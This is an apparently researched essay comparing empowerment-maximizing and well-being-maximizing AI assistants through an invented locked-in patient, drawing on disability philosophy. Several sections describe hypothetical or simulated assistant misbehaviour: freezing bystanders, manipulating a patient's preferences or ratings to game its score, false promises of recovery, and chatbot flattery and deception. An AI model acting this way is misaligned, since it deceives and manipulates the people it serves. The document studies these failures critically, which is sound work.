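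| | Claire | Paul | Plain sum | Heitzig and Potham's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 bit | 9 bits | 10 | 0.99 |
| Help Claire | 3 | 9 | 12 | 2.98 |
| Help Paul | 1 | 12 | 13 | 1.00 |

By the plain sum, the assistant should help Paul. By Heitzig and Potham's total it should help Claire, and Paul's car barely counts.

Heitzig and Potham also consider how an assistant would divide money between two people. If the same amount buys both people the same power, the assistant would normally split the money equally. But money probably buys Claire less, since she needs special equipment to do what Paul can do without it. Suppose both start with 0 bits of power, and each of ten units of money would buy Paul 1 bit or Claire half a bit. An assistant that maximized the plain sum of bits would give all ten units to Paul. One that maximized Heitzig and Potham's total would give six to Claire and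 four to Paul, leaving her with 3 bits and him with 4.

The total gives special protection to a person's last bit, the choice between two options. Heitzig and Potham prove that no gain, however large, to a limited number of others who have 1 bit each can make up for taking it away. The limit is 2^ξ − 1 other people, where the parameter ξ (xi) sets how strongly the total favours the least powerful. That is one person if ξ is 1, three if ξ is 2, and seven if ξ is 3.

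The proof is short when ξ is 1. If Claire and one other patient have 1 bit each, their penalties add up to 1. If Claire drops to zero bits, her penalty alone is 1, so the sum rises however much power the other patient gains. With two other patients at 1 bit each, the sum starts at 1.5, and dropping Claire to zero lowers it if both of the others end up with more than 2 bits. On a ward of three people with only yes-no codes, the assistant could therefore take Claire's code away if doing so gave the other two letter boards.

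Claire is much better protected when her options are weighed against those of people who have more. Someone with 9 bits has a penalty of only 1/512, so even unlimited power for 256 people like Paul would not make up for the loss of Claire's last bit. Heitzig and Potham admit that this much concern for the least powerful might seem extreme, but they defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights, the idea that everyone should have some choices that no benefit to others can override.

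This protection would be valuable to someone who has only a yes-no code, since no gain to a few better-off people could justify taking that code away, for example by reassigning the one nurse who can read the person's blinks. But the protection depends on the assessor giving that person a low score. If the assessor counts all of Claire's answers but, for Paul, counts only where he ends up, she outscores him, and the assistant would give him priority as the worse off.

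The protection also doesn't help someone whose score can't change. Under one of Heitzig and Potham's axioms, a person who would have the same power under two plans has no influence on the choice between them. A woman with total locked-in syndrome and no implant has the same empowerment whether or not someone reads to her in the evenings, so the assistant would spend the evening helping anyone whose score it could raise, even slightly.

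A more serious problem is that the total depends on whether the dead still count. If Claire dies and stays in the sum at 0 bits, the total for her and Paul falls from 0.99 to just below zero. If the assistant drops her from the sum, the total rises to 9, because her large penalty is gone. Heitzig and Potham's formula avoids this increase by adding up scores over a fixed group of people, as long as the dead remain in the group. They foresee trouble over who should count in very large groups, but the same trouble arises in a household of two.

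### A household with carers

Most studies of empowerment have the assistant help one person, with nobody else present. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) point out in *When Empowerment Disempowers* that homes and hospitals are not like that. Their simulations showed that an assistant that raises one person's empowerment can lower another's. In a conference abstract, *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance*, they give caregiving as a particular reason to study the problem, since a carer may want to increase someone's general autonomy and not just help with one task.

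The fullest results are in a revised version of the paper, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025). Each simulation has a user, a bystander and an assistant on a floor of 25 squares with walls and boxes. The user and the bystander each walk to a goal, and whenever one of them reaches it, a new goal appears somewhere else. The assistant learns to raise the user's effective empowerment over three steps and gets no reward for helping the bystander. For comparison, other assistants learn to help the user reach their goal.

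Yang and colleagues tested four kinds of assistant on 100 random layouts each. They counted a bystander as disempowered if the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random. The table shows how often this happened.

| What the assistant could do | Raises the user's empowerment | Pursues the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
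| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

An assistant that pursued the user's goal learned to freeze the bystander whenever the bystander moved near the user, probably because it treated those movements as interference. The empowerment-maximizing assistant did this much less. Yang and colleagues think this is because its calculations assume the bystander moves at random, so they already allow for the bystander getting in the way.

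These rates measure how often bystanders lost influence, but not how much they lost. The paper counts any drop, so an assistant whose effect on the bystander was random would also show a drop in about half the layouts. The 96 per cent is therefore much stronger evidence of a systematic effect than the figures near 50. The comparison with a random assistant also matters, because a robot that moves boxes at random will sometimes free a trapped bystander.

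The individual simulations show more clearly how the harm happens. In one, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stayed on the goal square, blocking it. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box. The assistant could have moved the box from anywhere on the floor but learned to leave it there, because the user never needed to go to that corner.

Claire would be in a similar position if a hospital bought an assistant to help her nurse. Helping Claire communicate would add little to the nurse's options, so the assistant might leave the letter board in a cupboard. Claire can't get the board herself, so she would go without it even if the assistant did nothing to her.

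If the assistant worked for Claire, the person at risk would be her carer. Her score depends on him being in the room, so an assistant that maximized it would try to keep him there, perhaps by calling him back whenever he sat down to lunch. An assistant that asked Claire what she wanted might learn that she wants him to have a break.

As a simple remedy, Yang and colleagues trained the assistant to raise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They used 110 new layouts in which people had to pick up a key before entering their goal. In 106 of these, an assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander. With the joint objective, the bystander's empowerment rose significantly in 52 per cent of the 106 and did not change significantly in the rest. The bystander also reached more goals, but the user reached fewer. Yang and colleagues gave both people equal weight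 and say there is no obviously correct way to choose the weights.

In Claire's household, the joint objective would have the same problem as a plain sum. It could favor her carer, who has far more options than she does, because adding to his may be easier. Heitzig and Potham's total would give her more weight, but it could also justify keeping the carer at her bedside, since an hour of his freedom would count for little against the last of her options.

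Yang and colleagues' way of estimating empowerment is also unsuitable for someone who depends on help. Their program has the person try each action while everyone else moves at random, and records where the person ends up. If a carer pushes Claire's wheelchair in the direction she chooses, the program would still model him as pushing it in a random direction. Her empowerment would be zero even with him beside her, and the assistant would assign no value to his staying or to her being able to signal to him. Heitzig and Potham's measure avoids this because it takes other people's likely responses into account.

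## Are fewer options a loss even when the person does not feel it?

Suppose Claire, the invented woman who can only blink, no longer misses the use of her legs. She rates her life at +3, and when her brother asks whether she would like to walk again, she signals that she rarely thinks about it. Her empowerment score is as low as it was when she minded. Philosophers disagree about whether losing options makes a life worse when the person no longer minds, and some who think the loss is bad also object to counting options.

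### Bad difference or mere difference?

On the bad-difference view, disabled people are likely to be worse off overall than they would be without the disability, even in a society that treated them justly. On the mere-difference view, they are likely to be neither worse nor better off. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes defends the mere-difference view of physical disability in *The Minority Body* (2016). According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she thinks that being disabled, like being gay or male, does not in itself make a person's life go worse. An interviewer for Bold Reasoning with Peter Singer compared a mere difference to having red hair and a bad difference to being in constant pain. Barnes accepted the comparison, though she somewhat regretted the terminology.

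Neither view is about every individual. Barnes writes that a disability can be good, bad or indifferent for someone, depending on what it is combined with. Campbell and Stramondo (2017), in *The Complicated Relationship of Disability and Well-Being*, likewise hold that most disabilities are neutral in one sense, but that no simple generalisation is possible in other important senses.

Both views set aside the harm done by prejudice and unjust policies, which makes them hard to apply to Claire. Her options disappear whenever her carer leaves. Her time alone is an effect of injustice if justice requires the state to pay for a carer at all hours, and an effect of the stroke if the state is already doing all that justice requires. Philosophers have no agreed account of what justice requires for disabled people, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being*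 (2026).

A common objection to the mere-difference view is that it would make it permissible to cause disabilities. *Disabilities and wellbeing* (Shepherd, 2018) describes the debate. Barnes replies that causing a disability is still usually wrong, because it interferes with people without their consent and because adjusting to a disability is hard. Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu answer that these reasons count equally against removing a disability. They argue that, by Barnes's reasoning, curing a foetus of a disability would be as wrong as changing its sex.

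### The Options Argument

One of the most common reasons for thinking that disability is a harm is that it takes away options. Crawley (2020), in *Disability, Options and Well-Being*, sets out this reasoning, the Options Argument, in four steps:

1. Losing valuable options can have both good and bad effects on a person's prospects, meaning how well their life is likely to go.
2. Disability takes away valuable options.
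3. When disability does this, the bad effects are greater than the good ones.
4. Therefore, to the extent that disability takes away valuable options, it lowers people's prospects.

The first step is to account for the burdens of choice. Someone buying a car may spend days comparing window tints and then regret the colour. Crawley doubts that these burdens make much difference to disabled people's prospects, because people usually rule out most options at a glance and agonise over a few, and most disabled people still have more than a few options.

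Crawley's argument needs only a weak tendency for people with more valuable options to do better. He does not claim to show that disabled people are worse off overall, or how large the loss is. Even if his argument is sound, it does not support scoring a life by its number of options, as empowerment does on a logarithmic scale.

A critic could deny the second step because disability also brings options. Deaf people, for example, can work in peace in a noisy room. Crawley replies that a hearing person can put on noise-cancelling headphones and someone who can walk can play wheelchair basketball, but a blind person can't become a surgeon. The second step is hard to dispute for locked-in syndrome, because it is difficult to name anything valuable that the syndrome makes possible apart from the company of other locked-in people or a memoir like Bauby's.

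### Many routes to the same good

Critics usually reject the third step instead. They argue that options matter mainly as routes to broad goods such as friendship, pleasure, knowledge and achievement, and that there are many routes to each. A blind woman can get plenty of beauty from Mozart, and a man who can't walk can enjoy wheelchair basketball. Adrienne Asch and David Wasserman compare lacking a sense with being unable to read. Literacy is valuable, but they see little reason to doubt that the best lives of our illiterate ancestors went as well as the best lives today. Barnes has also argued that fewer routes need not mean less good, as have Campbell and Stramondo.

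Empowerment partly allows for this, because it is a logarithm. Someone who goes from twenty options to nineteen loses only 0.07 bits, while someone who goes from two to one loses a full bit. But the formula doesn't distinguish routes to one good from routes to another. Suppose three of a woman's twenty options let her spend time with friends, and the other seventeen are television programmes. Losing the three would lower her empowerment by 0.23 bits, the same as losing any three programmes. On the critics' account, losing three programmes would hardly matter, while losing all three routes to friendship would be a disaster.

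### Why extra routes might still help

Crawley accepts that disabled people can reach all the main goods in life, but thinks that having more routes to each good helps them get more of it. One reason is taste. A blind woman may enjoy her job, but she might have enjoyed being a pilot more. Another reason is mood, since a novel is a poor substitute for friends when someone wants company. Andrić and Wündisch, whom Crawley cites on taste, also argue against the mere-difference view in *Is it Bad to Be Disabled?* (2015).

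Options can also be worth more when a person can combine them. A deaf person who lip-reads can't follow a conversation and watch a film at the same time. Crawley also imagines a student with chronic fatigue who only has the energy to run early in the morning. If he runs then, he is too tired to study well afterwards, even though both are still open to him.

Crawley also accuses his opponents of inconsistency. Barnes, like Campbell and Stramondo, counts the special options that disability brings, such as belonging to the disabled community, as benefits. But he argues that if people who have enough ways to obtain a good lose nothing when they lose one of them, they also gain nothing when they get another.

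Crawley's opponents could reply that extra routes help only people who have too few, and that the special options bring disabled people up to the threshold for having enough. He answers that disabled people's circumstances vary so much that some would fall short of any threshold, unless it was so low that most disabled people had already passed it. In that case, the special options would hardly benefit anyone.

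In *How to (Consistently) Reject the Options Argument*, Campbell, Stramondo and Wasserman (2021) deny the inconsistency and suggest that this general line of reasoning uses a double standard. People do treat many other lost options lightly. In *Human Disability*, the legal philosophers Gardner and Macklem (2014) observe that at their stage of life they can no longer become virtuoso composers or maths wizards, because other pursuits have filled their lives. Few people would say their careers had harmed them. Gardner and Macklem conclude that the main reason to give someone more abilities is that they have too few, not that they have fewer than other people.

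### When most routes close at once

The critics' reply is strongest for a single disability such as deafness and much weaker for locked-in syndrome, which can close most routes to most goods within a day. Asch and Wasserman limit their claim to the simple absence of a sense, a movement or a mental function, without pain or progressive illness. They also accept that enough disabilities in combination could make the remaining routes to an important good "shrink to the vanishing point", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry puts it.

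Crawley's reasons apply even more strongly to someone who can only blink. She reads, watches and speaks with her eyes, so she can't comment on a film without looking away from it. If she loved rock climbing, she may have no comparable activity left. She may want to be alone but need a carer to change the channel. Crawley also expects each extra option to be worth more to people who have fewer. He claims that the burdens of choosing, such as deliberation and regret, barely differ between disabled and non-disabled people, but this covers only people who still have many options. Someone with almost none is spared most of those burdens, but that does little to make up for the options she has lost.

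Shepherd reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He accepts that deafness, blindness and the loss of a limb are mere differences, but argues that locked-in syndrome is a bad difference because it takes away control over one's situation, meaning the capacity to seek good experiences, avoid bad ones, direct one's own thoughts and act on one's intentions in the world. Carers and equipment can increase this control. He thinks that control over one's inner life matters more for well-being than control over one's body, which would explain why some locked-in people do well. He concedes that locked-in syndrome might be a mere difference in an ideal society.

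Some of his evidence is weak. He notes that only five of Bruno's 65 respondents gave the top rating of +5, and takes lower ratings as a sign that the syndrome had reduced well-being. But most healthy people would also rate an ordinary year below the best time of their lives. He also cites Rousseau's survey as showing that electric wheelchairs and communication devices made a positive difference, but the survey did not establish a benefit from either.

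The link between speech and happiness in Bruno's survey better supports his view. Gardner and Macklem suggest that people call someone "disabled" only when the abilities they lost would have made many other things possible. Speech is such an ability, because it helps a person make friends, learn, tell jokes and ask for painkillers.

Bodily abilities can matter surprisingly little if a person has enough help and can communicate. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry quotes Connie Panzarino, who in 1990 described herself as mostly paralysed. She needed puréed food, a wheelchair she steered with her breath, and someone to reposition her every 20 minutes. She also ran a private psychotherapy practice, owned her home, made art with her mouth, and took her blender to restaurants so she could eat lobster with friends. She was not locked in, and her work as a psychotherapist required her to hold conversations.

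### How can a loss go unfelt?

Philosophers in this debate usually define harm by comparing a person's life with the life they would otherwise have had. If Claire would be at +4 without the stroke, she is worse off at +3, however content she is. She can't feel this difference, because she has no experience of the happier life. A good rating therefore can't show that she lost nothing. The household panels suggest there is usually some loss.

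It is harder to say whether she has lost anything if she would be at +3 either way. Theories of well-being give different answers:

| Theory | What makes a life go well | Has Claire lost anything if she is equally happy? |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Pleasant experiences | No, if her experiences are as good as they would have been |
| Desire theory | Getting what one wants | Only if some of her wishes now go unmet |
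| Objective list theory | Goods such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, whether or not one wants them | Possibly, if she has less of those goods |

The philosopher Dan Brock thought that disabled people might do well by subjective standards but less well by objective ones, because a serious disability can block valuable activities and limit self-determination. Campbell, Sven Nyholm and Jennifer Walter replied that prominent kinds of impairment are compatible with achievement, happiness, knowledge and rewarding relationships. Bruno's respondents were mostly comfortable with their relationships, but few spent their days on activities they thought important. This suggests that locked-in syndrome reduces some of these goods much more than others.

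Under these theories, the number of squares of floor Claire can reach matters only if reaching them leads to something she enjoys, something she wants or something that is good for her.

### Which options are worth having?

The capability approach gives options a more central place. The economist Amartya Sen introduced it in his 1979 lecture *Equality of What?*, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed her own version. On this approach, how well people are doing depends on what they are able to do and be, such as being well fed, getting about and taking part in their community. A real opportunity counts whether or not the person takes it. A man on a religious fast may be as hungry as a man in a famine, but the man on the fast has the option to eat.

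Sen's capability approach sounds like empowerment, but he objected to measuring freedom by counting options. A choice between three wonderful things gives a person more freedom worth having than a choice between three terrible ones. Replacing the hospital patient's nurse buttons with a heater and an air conditioner raised her empowerment, but on Sen's approach it would probably make her worse off.

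Nussbaum lists the capabilities that she thinks every person needs, including health, shelter, mobility, the use of the senses, thought and imagination, love and attachment, play, and a life that one has in some way chosen. Her earlier lists included the use of all five senses, which implied that no blind or deaf person could flourish. Since about 2000 she has worded the items more broadly, so that any combination of senses is enough.

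Unlike empowerment, the list distinguishes total locked-in syndrome from death, because a woman who can't move at all may still have her hearing, thoughts and attachments.

Nussbaum requires every capability on her list, including mobility. If being pushed in a wheelchair doesn't count as mobility, Claire can't flourish, whatever her rating. Jerome Segal objected that a life can go very well without one or more of Nussbaum's essential capabilities, and the surveys of locked-in people support him. An assessor could avoid the problem by wording the mobility item more broadly, as Nussbaum did with the senses, or by counting the carer's help.

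The approach also requires somebody to decide which options are valuable. Heitzig and Potham's neutrality axiom avoids this decision by treating all goals alike. If a list of valuable options gave special weight to family, an assistant would help the care-home resident who wants to see her grandson by opening the four rooms that include his. But it would also open them for a resident who dreaded her family's visits.

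### Could contented people be wrong?

Sen and Nussbaum could have asked people how satisfied they are instead of drawing up lists, but they thought the answers would hide injustice. In his 1979 lecture, Sen imagined a disabled man who is as happy as anyone else because he is naturally cheerful or expects little. A government that went only by happiness would have no reason to help him, although he can't get about. Nussbaum described poor women in an Indian village who had no reliable supply of clean water and seemed not to resent this until a government programme encouraged them to see their situation differently.

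The philosopher Jon Elster gave this problem its best-known form in *Sour Grapes* (1983). In Aesop's fable, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides they must be sour. His new preference is adaptive, meaning he formed it by adjusting to what he could get. Elster finds such preferences suspect because people form them without reflection, and Nussbaum because they settle for something worse than the person could otherwise have. Either account gives a reason to doubt the good ratings locked-in people give their lives, since anyone who has lost nearly every option has a strong motive to stop wanting things.

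This is the strongest reason to discount locked-in people's ratings, but unlike the fox, who never tasted the grapes, nearly all of them walked and talked for years. Few of Bruno's happy respondents said life was as good as it had ever been. They could still have come to think less of their old lives, which would raise their present ratings, or to idealise them, which would lower the ratings.

Crawley argues that disabled people rarely adapt completely. Some quadriplegic people still want to get about unaided, and some blind people want to see their children's faces. Part of his case depends on this. If disabled people wanted only what they could have, losing options would never deprive them of anything they preferred. Incomplete adaptation helps the Options Argument, but it also weakens the case for dismissing disabled people's ratings, because people who still want what they have lost have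 not simply adjusted to their situation.

Barnes argues that Nussbaum's version of the charge is circular when philosophers use it to show that disability is bad. They discount the reports of contented disabled people on the grounds that these people have settled for something worse, but whether their lives are worse is the question. A critic needs independent evidence to reject those reports. The studies that followed people into disability can't fully provide that evidence, because they also rely on people's ratings of their own lives.

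People's choices are more independent evidence, but for locked-in people that evidence is mixed. The Polish ALS patients would all choose their treatment again, but half of Bruno's happy respondents would refuse resuscitation.

Critics also apply the charge of adaptive preferences selectively. Parents lose sleep, money and free evenings, and many say that having children was the best thing they ever did. Few philosophers take this as evidence that their preferences are distorted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, the test for adaptive preferences should be the same for disability as for moving abroad, getting married or having a child. Singling out disabled people as unreliable would be an epistemic injustice, meaning it would wrong them by giving their word too little credit.

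Healthy people have also adapted to their circumstances. They believe life without movement would be unbearable because their own lives are organised around moving, and this prediction has often been wrong.

Stramondo (2021), in *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability*, argues that neither of the two main accounts of adaptive preference supports a blanket claim that disabled people's ratings are distorted. On the account based on reflection, a critic would have to examine how each person formed their view. Mr Jansen's change of mind about his feeding tube, for example, would pass that test. A woman who rates her life at +3 because a low score would upset her husband does not have an adaptive preference, though her rating is misleading.

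Trusting people's reports completely also has risks. In *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, Begon (2020) points out that people routinely adapt to mistreatment and deprivation and say that they are satisfied. She separates two questions that people tend to merge when they call a preference adaptive: whether someone's preferences are a good guide to their own well-being, and whether they are a good guide to what society owes them. A preference can be a poor guide to what society owes someone without the person being irrational or wrong about their own life.

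For example, a man who has communicated by blinking for ten years might rate his life at +4 and say that he doesn't need an eye-tracker. On Begon's distinction, his family and doctors can believe his rating, but the health service still has a duty to offer him the device. He has lost the ability to start a conversation, and he still has a claim to help in getting it back, even if he is content without it.

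## Would scoring people by their own reports work better?

An assistant could instead maximize Claire's own rating of her life. It would treat her sore shoulder if the pain lowered her rating, and let her carer go to lunch if she didn't mind. But it could also raise her rating without making her life any better.

### Changing the answer instead of the life

The ACSA scale allows this because Claire rates her present life against her own memories. An assistant could bring up the year of her divorce every morning, which would make the present look better by comparison. It could also choose when to ask for her rating. *Well-Being After Severe Brain Injury* (Graham and Naci, 2021) cites research in which the order of the questions, and even the weather that day, affected how people rated their lives. Claire's carer could prevent the assistant from choosing the timing by asking the questions himself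 at fixed times. But he would still record a higher rating if the assistant had changed what she wants.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem. Methods for training AI systems usually assume that a person's preferences stay the same. The paper instead models a person as having a "cognitive state", made up of preferences, beliefs and emotions, that the assistant's actions can change. The person scores the same event differently in different states. In one example, a man dislikes conspiracy theories, so the assistant loses 100 points the first time it shows him one. But seeing it turns him into a believer, who gives 100 points for each one after that. If the assistant adds up his scores as he gives them, its total is positive by the third showing, so it will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

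Suppose Claire wants an eye-tracker and rates her life at +1 each day without it. The assistant spends a month talking her out of wanting one, during which her rating falls to −2, and afterwards it rises to +2. She loses 90 points over the month, but the extra point a day makes up for that within three months. Getting her the eye-tracker might also bring her to +2, but the assistant would have no reason to prefer doing so unless it were quicker or less unpleasant.

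Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for simple cases with two cognitive states, where the assistant can permanently move the person from one to the other. If the person's long-run average score would be higher in the new state than the assistant could make it in the old one, an assistant that plans far enough ahead will always make the change. This is because any loss in score from making the change happens once, while the higher average lasts for the rest of the person's life.

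Planning less far ahead removes some of these incentives but creates others. An assistant that cared only about today's rating wouldn't spend a month trying to change Claire's mind. But it might tell her that she will be walking by Christmas, a promise that an assistant planning as far as Christmas would avoid. The paper's example is clickbait, which people enjoy at first but which later makes them lose trust in the recommendations.

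The designers could also have a different Claire do the scoring. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules and find a fault in each.

| Rule | Whose judgement counts | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Claire's at each moment | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final | Claire's at the end, applied to everything before it | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial | Claire's at the start | Holds her to views she may have outgrown |
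| Natural shifts | The views she would have held without the assistant | Gives no credit for helping her to better ones |
| Constrained real-time | Claire's at each moment, as long as the assistant leaves the course of her views unchanged | Often permits little except doing nothing |
| Myopic | Claire's now, looking one step ahead | Some bad influence still pays, and the assistant is less capable |
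| Privileged | One version of Claire that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to pick the version |
| Unanimous | Every version of Claire must like the result at least as much as having no help | Often permits only doing nothing |

If "the start" means before Claire's stroke, the initial rule has the same fault as Cannell's, which let her old opinions outweigh her present wish to live.

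These results describe what a perfect planner would do in small invented examples. The closest thing to real evidence concerns chatbots, which companies commonly train by having people compare finished answers. This method resembles the final rule, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that it may explain why chatbots sometimes flatter or deceive people.

Forbidding all influence would be a mistake, because it would rule out treating Claire's anxiety, which also changes how she sees her life. Influence may be the main reason to have a therapy chatbot. Carroll and colleagues show that two stories with identical mathematics can look like manipulation in one and help in the other, so no formula that contains only the scores can distinguish them.

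The unanimous rule handles Claire's case best. It would probably allow an eye-tracker beside her bed, since a Claire who has stopped wanting one loses little by having it there. It would not allow the assistant to talk her out of wanting one, because the Claire who still wants to talk to her brother would object. But the rule compares every action with the assistant doing nothing, and it is unclear what doing nothing means for someone whose ventilator and voice both depend on the assistant.

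### Should a new patient have to wait?

A person's first ratings after a stroke may be a poor guide to later ones. In Bruno's survey, people who had been locked in for longer were more likely to be happy. An assistant that acted on a new patient's despair could help end a life that she would later have rated at +3.

Bruno and colleagues therefore proposed a moratorium on requests to die. Such a request is generally legally valid only if the suffering is unbearable and irreversible, and they argue that nobody can call it irreversible until the patient's well-being has settled, which may take up to a year. Medical Xpress' *'Locked-in' patients happier than thought* (2011) quotes them as saying that requests for assisted suicide are valid only after patients have had a chance for their well-being to settle.

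Their survey doesn't support the figure of a year, because everyone in it had been locked in for longer than that, so it has no ratings from the period the moratorium would cover. Happiness was also more common among people who had been locked in longer, so a year may be too short for some people. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same patients for ratings every few weeks from the time they can first answer.

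Julian Savulescu objected in a letter to the journal that published the survey, according to BioEdge's *Most locked-in patients are happy, study finds*, and he makes the same argument in the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Ethical Lessons From Locked-In Syndrome*. He agrees that new patients should wait and see how they adapt, and thinks anyone who still wants to die after a suitable time should be allowed or helped to. But he thinks a competent person who knows about the research and doesn't want to wait should be allowed to die. He calls keeping that person alive "hard paternalism", which means overriding someone's informed choice for their own good.

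BioEdge presents Savulescu as defending this right even for clearly depressed patients, while in his post he defends it for people who are competent and informed. A commenter under the post, apparently Savulescu, writes that doctors must respect a depressed patient's refusal of treatment, food and fluids if the patient is still competent. The commenter does not think a competent person's wish for help to die is in itself a reason to give it, but would help people who are unhappy and whose lives also lack enough objective goods, such as deep relationships and achievements.

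Bruno and Savulescu are closer than the word "paternalism" suggests. Bruno is arguing about the legal conditions for helping someone die, and Savulescu's strongest claim is that people may refuse to be kept alive. A hospital could require a year's wait before euthanasia and still switch off a ventilator at once for a patient who understood what she was refusing. Bruno and Savulescu would still disagree about a new patient who needs no ventilator or feeding tube, since she has no life support to refuse.

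A person's wish to die can last for years. Tony Nicklinson, a British man, had a stroke in 2005 and two years later asked to be allowed to die. He was still asking in 2012, while the High Court considered his case (Daily Maverick, 2012). According to BioEdge's *Should people with locked-in syndrome be euthanased?*, he called his life "dull, miserable, demeaning, undignified and intolerable". The judges turned him down because of the law on murder, so the years he had waited made no difference to the ruling.

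An assistant that maximized ratings would handle all these cases badly, because it would use a request to die only as a clue to future ratings. Suppose it uses Bruno's results to forecast that a new patient has a 72 per cent chance of settling at +3 and a 28 per cent chance of settling at −4. The average is +1.0, so if death counts as zero, the assistant keeps her alive whatever she asks. But one estimate that allows for missing answers is that only 57 per cent of the association's members were happy, which would make the average almost exactly zero. Whether the assistant kept her alive would then depend on why some members didn't return the questionnaire.

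The negative half of the scale causes a worse problem. If someone will probably stay at −4, every further day lowers the total, so the assistant would score higher if she died, even if she wants to live. About one in seven of the unhappy people in Bruno's survey did want resuscitation. Zero on the ACSA scale is only the midpoint between the worst and best times a person remembers, so a negative score doesn't show that their life is worse than death.

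People usually write living wills before they have had to adapt to a disability. Savulescu thinks they should learn about adaptation first, but he would respect a refusal of treatment from someone who knew he would be happy, just as doctors respect Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse blood transfusions while their lives are going well. *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia* (Wijsbek, 2022) discusses the harder case of a woman who requested euthanasia when she learned she had early Alzheimer's disease and renewed the request three years later. When a person's earlier and later wishes conflict, somebody has to decide which has authority. A locked-in patient can settle this herself by blinking to cancel her living will, if someone has noticed that she is awake.

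### Feelings now or a judgement of the whole?

Before maximizing reports, the designers also have to decide what people should report on. Graham and Naci distinguish experienced well-being, which is how good or bad a person feels at a given moment, from evaluated well-being, which is how they judge their experiences afterwards. ACSA measures evaluated well-being, while Riis and colleagues measured experienced well-being in the dialysis patients they beeped.

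How an experience feels at the time can conflict with how people judge it afterwards. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, people held a hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C. When asked which trial they would repeat, a significant majority chose the longer one, although it included all the pain of the shorter one and more. People tend to judge an experience by its worst and last moments.

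Suppose Claire's carers have to stretch her stiff arms every day, which hurts. An assistant that maximized her evaluation of the day could add five milder but still painful minutes at the end, so that she remembers the stretching as less bad. An assistant that maximized her feelings at each moment would leave those minutes out. Momentary feelings seem the better guide here, since the only reason to want the extra pain is to improve a memory.

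Mood reports are a worse guide to anything that takes effort. Bauby might have reported a poor mood while dictating his memoir, even if he thought the book was the best thing in his life. An assistant that followed his mood might have put the television on instead. It would also have to weigh long spells of mild pleasure against short spells of severe pain, and Graham and Naci don't claim to have a precise way of doing that.

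They suggest that momentary feelings may matter more to locked-in people than an overall verdict on their lives, because patients' accounts dwell on everyday frustrations and pleasures. They concede that such accounts are themselves evaluations. Collecting reports of both momentary feelings and overall verdicts would test the idea and make cheating harder. Reminding Claire of her divorce might raise her ACSA rating but would hardly improve her mood from moment to moment, while a drug that kept her pleasantly dazed might improve her mood without making her think her life was going well.

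Another advantage of momentary feelings is that observers may be able to detect them in people who can't report anything. Graham and Naci think that behaviour could reveal pleasure and pain, and that brain measurements might too. Without such evidence, a woman with total locked-in syndrome adds nothing to total reported well-being, whatever happens to her. An assistant on her ward that maximized reported well-being would then neglect her, just as one that maximized empowerment would. Filling the gap with outsiders' guesses is risky. *Ethics of neuroimaging after serious brain injury* argues that intuition may give poor insight into such lives.

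How good a report needs to be depends on its use. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Should minimally conscious patients be allowed to end their lives* (2012) casts doubt on whether these patients, who unlike locked-in patients have reduced mental functioning, could make an autonomous choice about dying, which takes complex reasoning. Such a patient's signal might still be good enough to justify giving a painkiller.

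### Weighting options by the person's own goals

Several designs combine a person's options with what the person wants. Heitzig and Potham's compromise weights each possible goal by how likely the person is to have it, which turns the plain sum into an average. By changing how fast the robot learns and forgets, its designers could move it anywhere between an assistant that only expands options and one that only pursues the person's goals.

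This corrects the worst results of plain counting. The earlier assistant withheld a painkiller because it would raise Claire's error rate on yes-no questions from 10 to 20 per cent. Let w be the probability that she wants pain relief, and 1 − w the probability that she wants to get the answer she intends. With an exponent of 2, the weighted average is w + 0.64(1 − w) with the painkiller and 0.81(1 − w) without it, so the assistant gives her the painkiller if w is above about 15 per cent.

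But to estimate w, the assistant has to learn Claire's goals, and someone who can only blink can give it few clues. If it learns fast, one bad afternoon could outweigh years of steady wishes, and if it learns slowly, it may keep serving the wishes she had before the stroke.

The weights also bring back the assistant's incentive to change Claire's mind. Suppose she is equally likely to want to walk, which the assistant can't bring about, and to want music, which it can. The average is one half, so her power is −1 bit. If the assistant persuades her to stop wanting to walk, her power rises to 0. The unweighted formula would not reward this, because her actual wishes don't affect the score. The designers could block this by scoring the future with today's weights, but that is the initial rule, which has its own fault.

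Heitzig and Potham expect that even with the unweighted version, their robot might sometimes give people false beliefs about how others will behave, if that helped those people reach their goals. They propose a penalty to discourage this. They suggest the weighted version as an idea for future research and don't report testing it.

### A floor under the options

Another design would maximize Claire's rating without letting her options fall below some level. Heitzig and Potham mention in passing that a robot could maximize something else while using their long-term total as a constraint, for example by never letting it fall below its starting value.

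A floor would stop the assistant from keeping Claire happy with drugs that left her unable to answer, or from taking away her letter board because spelling frustrated her. Above the floor, the assistant would go by her own ratings, so it would treat her pain and wouldn't pursue options she doesn't care about. But the floor wouldn't stop it from talking her out of wanting an eye-tracker, because no longer wanting one doesn't reduce what she can do.

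The right level for the floor is hard to set. The painkiller would reduce Claire's power over each question from 0.70 to 0.36 bits, so a floor of 0.5 would forbid it and a floor of 0.3 would allow it. In ALS, no assistant could maintain a floor set at the patient's starting level, because she loses abilities whatever it does. Heitzig and Potham warn that a constraint of this kind may be impossible to satisfy. The designers could instead require that the patient have at least as many options as she would without the assistant.

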